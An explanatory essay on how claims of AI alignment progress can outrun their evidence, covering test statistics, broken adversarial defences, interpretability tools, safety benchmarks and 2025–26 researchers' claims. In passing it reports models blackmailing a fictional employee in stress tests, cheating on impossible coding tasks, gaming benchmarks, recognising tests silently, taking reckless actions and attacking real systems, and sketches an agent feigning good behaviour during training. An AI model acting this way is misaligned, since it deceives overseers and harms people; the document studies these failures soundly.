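# Overclaiming alignment progress and the cost to future warnings

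## What does it mean to overclaim alignment progress?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model can be misaligned in small ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, or in large ways, such as breaking through a security restriction to finish a task. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the examples of an AI that influences people to do things they otherwise would not, and one that undermines human control.

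No developer has a training method that guarantees alignment, so developers also use safeguards. These are measures that reduce harm from AI systems: monitoring, isolation from networks, outside review, slower release, and alignment research. OpenAI combines several of them because it thinks no single intervention is likely to be enough. Every safeguard requires giving up some money, time or performance, and someone's willingness to pay for a safeguard is the most they will give up for it.

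Outsiders learn how alignment is going largely from documents that developers write about their own models. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its test results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons to publish one: its evidence builds public trust, and third parties can check the methods. The card usually includes an alignment assessment, which tests how the model behaves rather than what it can do. The AI company Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with a limited group of partners in April 2026. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model drew on simulated conversations, staff reports from pilot use, analysis of the model's internal activity, and tests by outside groups.

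A risk report uses such results as evidence for a conclusion about how much danger remains. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low, "but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by the independent evaluator METR. The format had expanded by February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presented its case on sabotage as a series of numbered claims, including one about what to expect given experience with earlier models and another about what the alignment assessment found.

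An overclaim of alignment progress is a statement that is stronger or broader than the evidence for it at the time, whether or not it later proves true. Breadth causes most of the problems, because slightly rewording a modest result about one test can make it seem to support a claim about the whole field.

### Four levels of claim

Take an invented example. A developer writes 520 prompts to test for deception under pressure. Each prompt gives the model a role and a reason to mislead (a sales agent, say, whose product has a fault), and the developer compares the reply with what the same model answers to a neutral question. In 520 prompts the model never contradicts its neutral answer. The developer can now report any of the following:

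1. A score on one test: "The model gave no deceptive answer in 520 prompts."
2. A property of one model: "This model does not deceive its users."
3. A class of failure handled: "We know how to train deception out of models."
4. The whole problem solved: "We know how to align AI."

Inferring the property from the score takes more trials than one might guess. If the model deceives in a fraction *p* of such conversations, the chance of no failures over *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works through a test of this size. Zero failures in 520 prompts rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that held a million such conversations a day could deceive people some 5,700 times daily without contradicting the test result. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the model would still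 pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and it would take 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If the developer wrote ten variants of each of 52 scenarios, and the correlation between variants was 0.1, the 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

A second gap separates the test from real use, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not narrow it. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, and deliberate attackers may write prompts that look much more like the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, widens the gap further because a model that recognizes a test may behave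 well only there. Some settings are also hard to imitate. Anthropic found that its automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview could not reproduce long working sessions on networked computers, and so gave no clear sense of how severe the model's rare reckless actions could be. To claim the property, the developer in the example needs records from actual use, and ideally some examination of the model's internals, as well as a longer list of prompts.

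A score also needs construct validity, the psychologists' term for measuring what it is meant to measure. As *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) points out, a model can give the right answer about the ethics of lying and still lie when telling the truth has a downside. The invented test avoids that problem by looking at conduct, but its score may reflect capability rather than honesty. A more capable model keeps its facts straighter, so it will contradict itself less often whether or not it has become more honest. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training, which lets developers present an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain.

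The 520 clean results still have value. By Kaur's arithmetic, they shift the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. Kaur considers that a stronger claim than current system cards make, which would mean that developers can understate a result as well as overstate it.

The third claim is about a method, but the test result doesn't show whether any particular method caused the model's good behaviour, which might come from anything in its training. To support the claim, the developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the method, then show that the difference holds on tests the method's designers never used. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives an example. AI agents invented training methods against ten failures, including deception, in small open models,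 and tuned each method on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, in simulated conversations of up to five turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements mostly held. When the agents tuned on a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so one test is unlikely to be enough to support the third claim. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, for instance by building training data to imitate the benchmark, which can raise a score without improving the underlying behaviour.

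Chen and colleagues demonstrate a substantial reduction in ten known failures, and they say that one of their most striking results, on an early version of a large commercial model, does not directly apply to overall alignment. The fourth claim has to cover failures that nobody has listed yet, models more capable than any in existence, and tasks on which people cannot tell good work from bad. Benchmarks help least with those tasks, because whoever writes a benchmark has to know the right answers. Clean test results are also weak evidence when failures are rare. Kaur compares two possible failure rates for a model, one half the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 independent trials without a failure would less than double the odds that the model has the lower rate. When the first failure could be catastrophic, rates in that range are the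 ones that matter. Evidence for the fourth claim would have to come largely from sources other than testing, such as an understanding of why the training works.

An optimist could reasonably reply that if the same broad methods have worked on one class of failure after another, we should expect them to work on the next. That may well be right, but it is a forecast that depends on future failures resembling past ones, and a developer who believes it can word it as a forecast. OpenAI is cautious about this, treating lessons from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

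Real documents contain both careful and careless steps up this ladder. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic opens its alignment summary with the words "In tests of its behavior", which keeps the claim close to the evidence. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results from tests of dangerous capabilities and conclude that the models are safe enough, usually without explaining why the results support that conclusion. Those tests measure what models can do rather than whether they are aligned, but an alignment claim can leave out the same explanation.

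### Overclaims, honest errors and lies

Whether a claim goes beyond its evidence is a separate question from whether it is false. A false reassurance is a statement that a danger is absent or handled when it is not. Suppose the developer in the example reports, with 95% confidence, that the deception rate is below 0.57%, and the true rate is 0.8%. The statement was false but reasonable, because a 95% bound is sometimes wrong. A developer who announces from the same data that the model never deceives anyone has overclaimed, even if that turns out to be true. A developer who got twelve deceptive answers, deleted them and reported none has lied, regardless of the quality of the evidence, because the developer knew the report was false.

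A claim can be an overclaim when it is made and become more reasonable later. In 2018 a prominent paper declared that machine translation had reached human parity, but critics showed that its experiment could not support this. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that by 2025 the same claim looked much more reasonable. It was still an overclaim in 2018, because later progress did not fix the experiment.

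Published ratings of AI risk also change, and a change alone does not show that the earlier rating was an overclaim. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, records that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating could have been sound for the earlier models. The same document records that Anthropic retroactively worsened a rating for chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. This case is harder to judge, because whether the original rating was an honest error or an overclaim depends on how thoroughly anyone had checked the filters before relying on them.

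Most exaggeration probably involves no deceit. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that even the people who built a model have difficulty knowing how well it performs. However, Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, to support its marketing. California's 2025 law on large AI developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes a roughly similar distinction between deceit and honest error. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere developer with no evidence would not be exempt.

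### Bowman on overclaiming and underclaiming

Researchers argued about overclaiming capabilities before they argued about overclaiming alignment progress. Bowman wrote *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) as a language-technology researcher at New York University, four years before becoming first author of Anthropic's pilot risk report. Bowman argues that overclaiming can encourage people to deploy systems recklessly where mistakes do real damage, and that the field loses credibility when it overclaims, and therefore influence over the people who deploy those systems.

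Most of the paper is about the opposite fault, underclaiming, which Bowman uses to mean implying that the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. The examples come from respectable research. In 2017 two researchers showed that a simple program could fool the leading systems, though not people, by adding text to reading-comprehension passages. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that set, yet later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current" systems. Bowman also sampled ten analysis papers at random from a 2021 conference, and none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. Other papers quoted low scores on test sets made up only of questions that a particular system had got wrong, so that system would score zero however good it was.

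Bowman argues that researchers who are too gloomy can lose influence. For example, a researcher who wants a company to fix or withdraw a biased résumé-screening system might argue that the system does not understand language. The company uses the system every day and can see that it works well enough for the company's purposes, so it has little reason to trust the researcher after that. It will probably ignore the researcher's next claim, that the system is biased. This claim is accurate, but the company's own experience would never reveal the bias because the harm falls on the applicants.

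The mechanism is plausible, but Bowman argues for it without measuring it. The paper contains no survey of companies and no example of one that stopped listening. The mechanism also depends on listeners being able to check the claims they hear. A company can see whether a screening tool works but can hardly see whether a model would misbehave once in 100,000 sessions, so an exaggerated alarm about alignment might take much longer to expose.

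Underclaiming in alignment means exaggerating how badly models behave. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, for doing this. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which devoted researchers collected impressive anecdotes and ran too few controls. One of their examples is the much-repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues still think scheming deserves serious study, and say not every criticism applies to every paper.

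The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, took up their critique, and Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes him calling the tests "effectively designed to grab headlines". Researchers behind one of the best-known tests, in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, replied that they had prominently described it as a stress test, and that shocking demonstrations help to show what the risks look like. The episode fits Bowman's prediction, because loose readings of real results gave a critic grounds for dismissal. But it is weak evidence that the exaggeration changed anyone's mind, because nothing in it shows that Sacks would have listened to a more careful version. An exaggerated test also differs from a false alarm, which is a warning of a danger that does not arrive, because the danger may still arrive after a bad experiment.

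### Two ways an overclaim could do damage

Bowman's two harms of overclaiming correspond to two effects, and the evidence for each has to be quite different.

The credibility effect concerns later warnings, where credibility means how far a speaker's statements move a listener's beliefs. Suppose a developer announces that it has dealt with deception, the announcement proves wrong, and people find out. When the developer or its colleagues later warn of something worse, listeners' beliefs move less than they would have. The effect requires every one of these steps, and the last is the least obvious. Bowman observes that when good benchmark numbers keep ending in disappointment, it is rational to distrust the next good numbers. That is a reason to discount good news, but people may not discount bad news from the same source. One could argue that a known optimist who sounds worried deserves extra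 attention.

The complacency effect occurs when listeners believe the reassurance and stop paying for safeguards. Suppose a company thinks it has a 4% chance of an AI accident costing $100 million, and a monitoring system would halve that chance. The system is then worth up to $2 million to the company. If a claim of progress persuades the company that the chance is only 1%, the system is worth at most $500,000, and the company will no longer buy it at a price of $1 million. This is a sensible saving if the claim is correct, as optimists about alignment would expect, but it leaves the company underprotected if the claim is too strong.

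Overclaiming can cause complacency for as long as people believe the reassurance, but it damages credibility only once the mistake comes out. Anthropic, which called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, describes something close to complacency among its own staff, even though no public claim had been discredited. They found the model so reliable that they used it more widely, often with greater access and less human supervision than earlier models had. Its capability also contributed, since a more capable model is more useful when left alone. On rare occasions, it took reckless actions whose potential severity the company had not foreseen.

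Exposing an overclaim can even push the two effects in opposite directions. A company that learns it was wrongly reassured may trust the developer less and buy the monitoring system after all. If surveys taken after the exposure showed that trust fell and spending on safeguards rose, that would support the first half of the credibility effect but show that complacency had decreased.

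## Which machine-learning safety problems were declared solved too early?

Researchers have exposed several overclaims about the safety of machine-learning systems over the past decade, and in the older cases enough time has passed to see what followed. This section covers three cases in detail: defences of image classifiers, tools for explaining what a network computes, and safety benchmarks. The people who made the claims mostly said that a method worked, not that the problem was solved, and nothing suggests that they were lying. They published their methods, and often their code, so other researchers could repeat the tests. Tests of the claims AI companies have made about whole models since 2025 are much harder to repeat.

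### Defending image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures, for example as "car". An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) show a photograph of a car that a network labels as a cat after such a change. They worry that a driverless car might fail to stop for a vehicle altered this way.

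They proposed a defence called defensive distillation. The developer trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. A picture of a handwritten 7 might then carry the label "92% a 7, 6% a 1". They expected this to produce a smoother network, whose answers would be harder to change with small alterations to the input. The attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network for handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on one for small colour photographs. They concluded that distilled networks were "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings".

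They got these figures using an existing attack, which Papernot had helped to design. An attack can only put an upper limit on how robust a network is. If it succeeds, the network is vulnerable, but if it fails, either the network is robust or the attack is weak. Testing on more pictures doesn't show which is true, just as more prompts of the same kind don't show how a language model behaves in real use.

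Defensive distillation seemed to work because it had been tested against a weak attack. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made small changes to a standard attack and fooled a distilled network on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks were no more resistant to attack than unprotected ones.

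The original test had gone wrong for a numerical reason. A classifier gives each label a score, and its last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If two labels have scores that differ by *d*, the runner-up gets a probability of 1/(1 + eᵈ). A gap of 2 gives it 12%. If both scores are multiplied by 35, the gap becomes 70 and the runner-up gets about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The labels are still in the same order, and it takes the same change to the pixels to swap them. But an attack that relies on how the probability responds to small changes now gets almost no signal. Distillation inflated the scores in roughly this way. Papernot and colleagues reported that it shrank the network's gradients, meaning the sensitivity of its output to small changes in the input, by a factor of 10³⁰. They thought the smaller gradients explained the network's new strength, but the smaller gradients had instead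 stopped their attack from working.

The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped a second attack. That attack also already existed, so the result did little to answer the criticism. A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. Even they described the method as "one of the only defenses giving strong security guarantees" at the time, which suggests it was well regarded. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that the method "can now be evaded" and proposes a repaired version, but the networks had been just as vulnerable in 2015. It was true throughout that one attack mostly failed, but concluding from this that the networks were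 secure was an overclaim.

The same mistake then spread. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ICLR 2018, a leading conference, as "teeming with defense methods". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner rechecked the defences in nine of its accepted papers, all presented as holding up even if the attacker had full access to the network. They left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs and one that made a weaker claim. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they hid the signal that attacks follow but left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

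An ordinary network labels about 95% of the small colour photographs correctly. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the four broken defences tested on those photographs, and to 0% for the two tested on a harder set of images. Three of the six papers had proposed combining their defence with another, but these figures are for each defence alone.

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training held up well when Athalye and colleagues retested it. The method generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The defended network kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues said their experiments didn't invalidate the original claims. Mądry and colleagues had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues went on to recommend. Their result was sound, in a field with a bad record, but fairly modest,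 since the network was still wrong more than half the time under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a test of a defence has gone wrong. One is that the attack still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on how much it can change them. An attacker could then simply replace the car with a cat, so anything short of complete success means that the attack is broken. Another is that attackers who can't see inside the network do better than attackers who can. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but researchers came to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show the signs.

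By 2020 the testing of defences appeared to have improved a great deal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against a particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from the three main conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its original paper had reported, and in most cases to that of a baseline network.

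They needed no new techniques to do this, and they judged the fault to be "methodological rather than technical". Researchers often tested their own defence with an adaptive attack that had broken someone else's, without working out what to change. Some set the attack to maximise a quantity that poorly predicted whether it would fool the network, so even a perfect search could have failed. Several papers claimed that adding their idea to adversarial training made it stronger, but in many of those cases the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. One of the thirteen defences masked gradients on purpose, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown why that doesn't work.

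Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, and they allow that some of the ideas may have merit in a better form. But they also say they reported every defence they initially selected, whatever the result. Language-model developers have since taken up the habit of attacking their own defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company compared with paid outsiders trying to get past its biological-weapons filters.

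### Explaining what networks compute

Interpretability, the study of a network's workings, is attractive as evidence about alignment because it might reveal a fault that no test had triggered. But its tools have also looked more informative than they were.

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. A convincing map for the label "dog" highlights the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods, and proposed two checks. The first is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. The second is to train a network on pictures with scrambled labels, which leave it nothing sensible to learn. If a map explains what a network has learned, either change should alter the map.

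For some methods the map stayed much the same. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs neither a trained network nor any training data. An outline of a dog looks like an explanation of the label "dog" because the dog was in the picture. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The review describes maps that sensibly picked out the shape of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than guessing. It also notes that some maps looked alike before and after the change even though they differed on numerical measures. Failing the check by eye therefore shows that people can't judge a map by looking at it, as they had been doing, but it doesn't prove that the map contains no information about the network.

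The more recent history concerns language models and a much larger investment. Interpretability researchers had long found single neurons hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one recognisable concept.

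In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, asked whether the autoencoder was useful. They had put a lot of effort into it, hoping that a little extra work would make models "super interpretable and easy to play with". Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the autoencoder's features against, so they tested it on a practical task, detecting from a model's internal activity whether a user's request was harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that used different data and different ways of disguising a request. For instance, a harmful prompt might be presented as role-play, and a harmless one might only ask how many words a nasty sentence contained.

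The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity. The probe was nearly perfect, including on the new tricks. A detector built on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, the detector did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because the autoencoder was meant to isolate the important concepts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe that used only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, so the autoencoder seemed to be discarding relevant information.

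Smith and colleagues noted that the model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. The autoencoder had also helped them find formatting quirks in their data that a detector could have exploited, and removing the quirks made the task easier for the probe. They say they gave the research lower priority because other groups were getting negative results on other tasks, and that this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They speculated that the field had over-invested in the research, but they didn't call the tool useless.

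Later work has mostly pointed the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting bad data, a task on which autoencoders had initially looked promising. Because the true features of a real model are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a real model in ways that matter, but a tool that reliably found real features would probably have done much better on it.

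Both of the large company teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a similar shift by Anthropic's team. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

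The change of priorities is only weak evidence that anyone had overclaimed. Lindsey does say that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the reasoning for the change is about urgency. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. Models have also attacked real computer systems, and people want to know why. A team might reasonably drop a long-term project for those reasons even if the project were going well.

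Some newer tools produce explanations that are easier to believe, which is a reason to test them harder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built by training one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to recover the activity from the description. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second copy, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. The researchers therefore confirmed the audit findings with independent methods and compared the tool with alternatives on a model they had deliberately misaligned.

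The field may also have been too pessimistic about reading individual neurons. The case for sparse autoencoders rested on the belief that neurons can't be read directly because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for this belief. In the image network behind the most famous examples, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. Cammarata calls the larger argument a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some support from language models, where a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less in the sampled cases.

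If this holds up, the pessimism was itself a mistake, and it helped lead researchers to build a tool they may not have needed. Shone and Dunlap have at least tested the new optimism early. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which they published the same day, reports that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search.

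### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Defensive distillation passed early tests of robustness to adversarial examples but failed a harder one. A safety benchmark can mislead even when its scores are accurate, because they may measure something other than progress on safety. *Safetywashing* found across dozens of models that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability.

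A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's capability fully predicts its safety score. A hypothetical correlation of 0.8 would mean that capability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in safety scores between models. Suppose that across existing models the safety score is on average 20 points plus 0.8 times the capability score. A developer's old model scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety, exactly as this trend predicts. Its new model scores 70 for capability and 77 for safety. The developer can truthfully announce a 17-point improvement in safety, but the trend predicts 16 of those points from the increase in capability alone. At most one point could be due to the developer's safety work, and that might easily be noise.

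If existing models are more truthful simply because they know more, users still benefit, and nobody has to fund special research to get that benefit. But the correlation between knowledge and truthfulness describes past models and might break down for more capable ones. It also gives no reason to credit the developer's safety methods, which are usually the subject of a claim of alignment progress.

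*Safetywashing* proposes that safety research pursue goals that researchers can separate empirically from general gains in capability. This seems like a sensible rule for deciding where to spend research money, but a low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have no correlation either. A highly correlated benchmark may still help researchers judge whether a particular model is fit for a particular job, but it can't show on its own that a safety method worked.

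### Why the first tests came out well

In most of these cases, the people who chose the first test had also built the method or were invested in it. This matters even if they were honest. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there isn't one. A defender who has seen several attacks fail has no obvious point at which to stop testing, and has a finished paper if they stop there. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* openly describes this temptation. The team "really wanted SAEs to win", and promising results repeatedly tricked them until they tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare against. They and the Google DeepMind team caught their own mistakes by looking for the comparisons most likely to undercut their results.

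The comparison often took little effort. An edge detector was enough to cast doubt on saliency maps, and a linear probe beat the sparse autoencoder. For safety benchmarks, the researcher only needs models' capability scores. Each comparison is a way to check how good the result would have looked if the method had contributed nothing.

The original tests also measured a stand-in for the goal. Researchers judged a network's robustness by whether a known attack failed, and an explanation by whether the map looked right. Smith and colleagues think that work on autoencoders should focus much less on improving the trade-off between using few features and reconstructing the activity accurately, and more on whether the features are useful. Developers can likewise judge a method for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by whether the model starts failing a test of that knowledge. Shone and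 Dunlap looked inside such models and found that most of the methods they tried seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

These cases don't show that most claims of safety progress fail. They are well known because the claims went wrong, and methods that passed a recheck get less attention. The recheck of nine defences comes closest to an unbiased count because it covered every paper of its type at one conference, but it is limited to one year and one problem.

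### Lost credibility or better tests?

There is good evidence that testing improved. Within three years, adaptive attacks went from rare to nearly universal in tests of new defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke the work of thirteen teams, all of which had released their code or shared it on request. They sent their results to all thirteen teams before submitting the paper. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. In interpretability, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a new way to explain image classifiers and runs the 2018 randomisation check on it as a standard test.

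However, better testing habits didn't make the claims reliable. Nearly all of the thirteen defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks, yet all thirteen were broken. Researchers can adopt a norm faster than they learn to apply it well, and the misuse of the five warning signs looks like another example.

It is much harder to say whether the field lost credibility. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Conferences kept accepting such papers, including the one that masked gradients on purpose. That could mean that reviewers still trusted them, or that they had never given any one paper much weight. Neither of the two large rechecks measured trust, which would have required asking the same people before and after. Tramèr and colleagues counted how researchers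 tested their defences, but didn't ask engineers, funders or the public whether they believed the next one less. Smith and colleagues reported how their own view of autoencoders had changed, but didn't measure whether outsiders came to think less of interpretability or more of a team that published its disappointments.

The 2019 guidelines come closest to a case where a warning ought to lose credibility because someone giving it had wrongly reassured people before. One of their nine authors was Papernot, who had led the work on defensive distillation. The guidelines warned that tests like those in the 2015 paper were inadequate, and within a year or so nearly everyone who proposed a defence was at least attempting the stronger kind of test. Papernot's earlier mistake evidently didn't stop people from listening. But the shift had begun before the guidelines appeared, and Papernot's co-authors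 included Carlini, one of the two researchers who had broken the defence. The audience also consisted of specialists who could run the attacks themselves. Someone who hears a warning about a large commercial model usually can't do that, and has to decide how far to trust the speaker.

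## What was said about alignment in 2025 and 2026, and how did it hold up?

Between November 2025 and April 2026, several prominent alignment researchers gave hopeful accounts of how the work was going. Outsiders could not easily rerun the tests behind those accounts, but they can roughly check the claims against disclosures from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents had attacked real systems or real people during tests. Most of the claims were hedged, and several hold up only if those hedges are included.

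### The claims, from November 2025 to April 2026

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in November 2025 that alignment was more or less happening by default. In Garriga-Alonso's view, models had kept getting better at doing what developers meant as developers added training, contrary to the traditional fear that hard training on an imperfect measure of what people want would leave an AI with values nobody intended. The argument was that a model picks up a good understanding of right and wrong from human writing, later training pushes it towards the good side fairly easily, and each aligned model can help align its successor. Garriga-Alonso was not certain of this, invited counter-evidence, and still wanted developers to take the obvious precautions.

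Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a further argument that, because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to train, no single model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety that December, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

One reader answered the original argument with a figure from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testers gave the model programming tasks that had no honest solution and asked it to say so instead of cheating, but it cheated 35% of the time.

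Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* the same month. Hubinger adapted it from an internal document, not as a reply to Garriga-Alonso, and agreed with part of the optimistic case. Hubinger considered current models "pretty well aligned" and did not expect developers to fail at training away behavioural problems that are easy to detect. Hubinger worried about problems that nobody had yet met in their hard form. People could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable, but they might be unable to do this with a system much smarter than they are. The misaligned models that researchers had found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad intentions and hid them poorly.

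At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 had lowered that to 1–5%. Hubinger's highest 2024 estimate, 20–25%, was for training that rewards a model for its results in the world over a long period. If a developer trains a model to run a business for profit, for example, the training rewards gathering money and influence because they help, and it may produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. Such an agent has a reason to behave well until training is over, and while it behaves well, the training has no errors to correct. Developers had done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about how it would turn out.

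Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more hopeful. Leike's January 2026 post is titled *Alignment is not solved* and subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Its main evidence came from automated auditing. One model tries to make the model under test misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. Another model grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved at around the same time. Earlier in 2025, Leike had been nervous enough about misbehaving models to write an internal memo, which Leike now thought had aged badly.

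Leike's strongest statement was about agentic misalignment, Anthropic's name for the behavior it had seen in scenarios like the one where a model blackmails a fictional employee. Leike wrote that after some simple additions to the training data, it "went to essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This result comes from one family of tests, but the term sounds as if it covers anything an agent might do wrong, so a reader could easily conclude more than Leike claimed. Leike also called the audits very imperfect, and wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what the models produced. Aligning superhuman models remained unsolved. Leike hoped people would only have to build a model as good as themselves at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do the rest.

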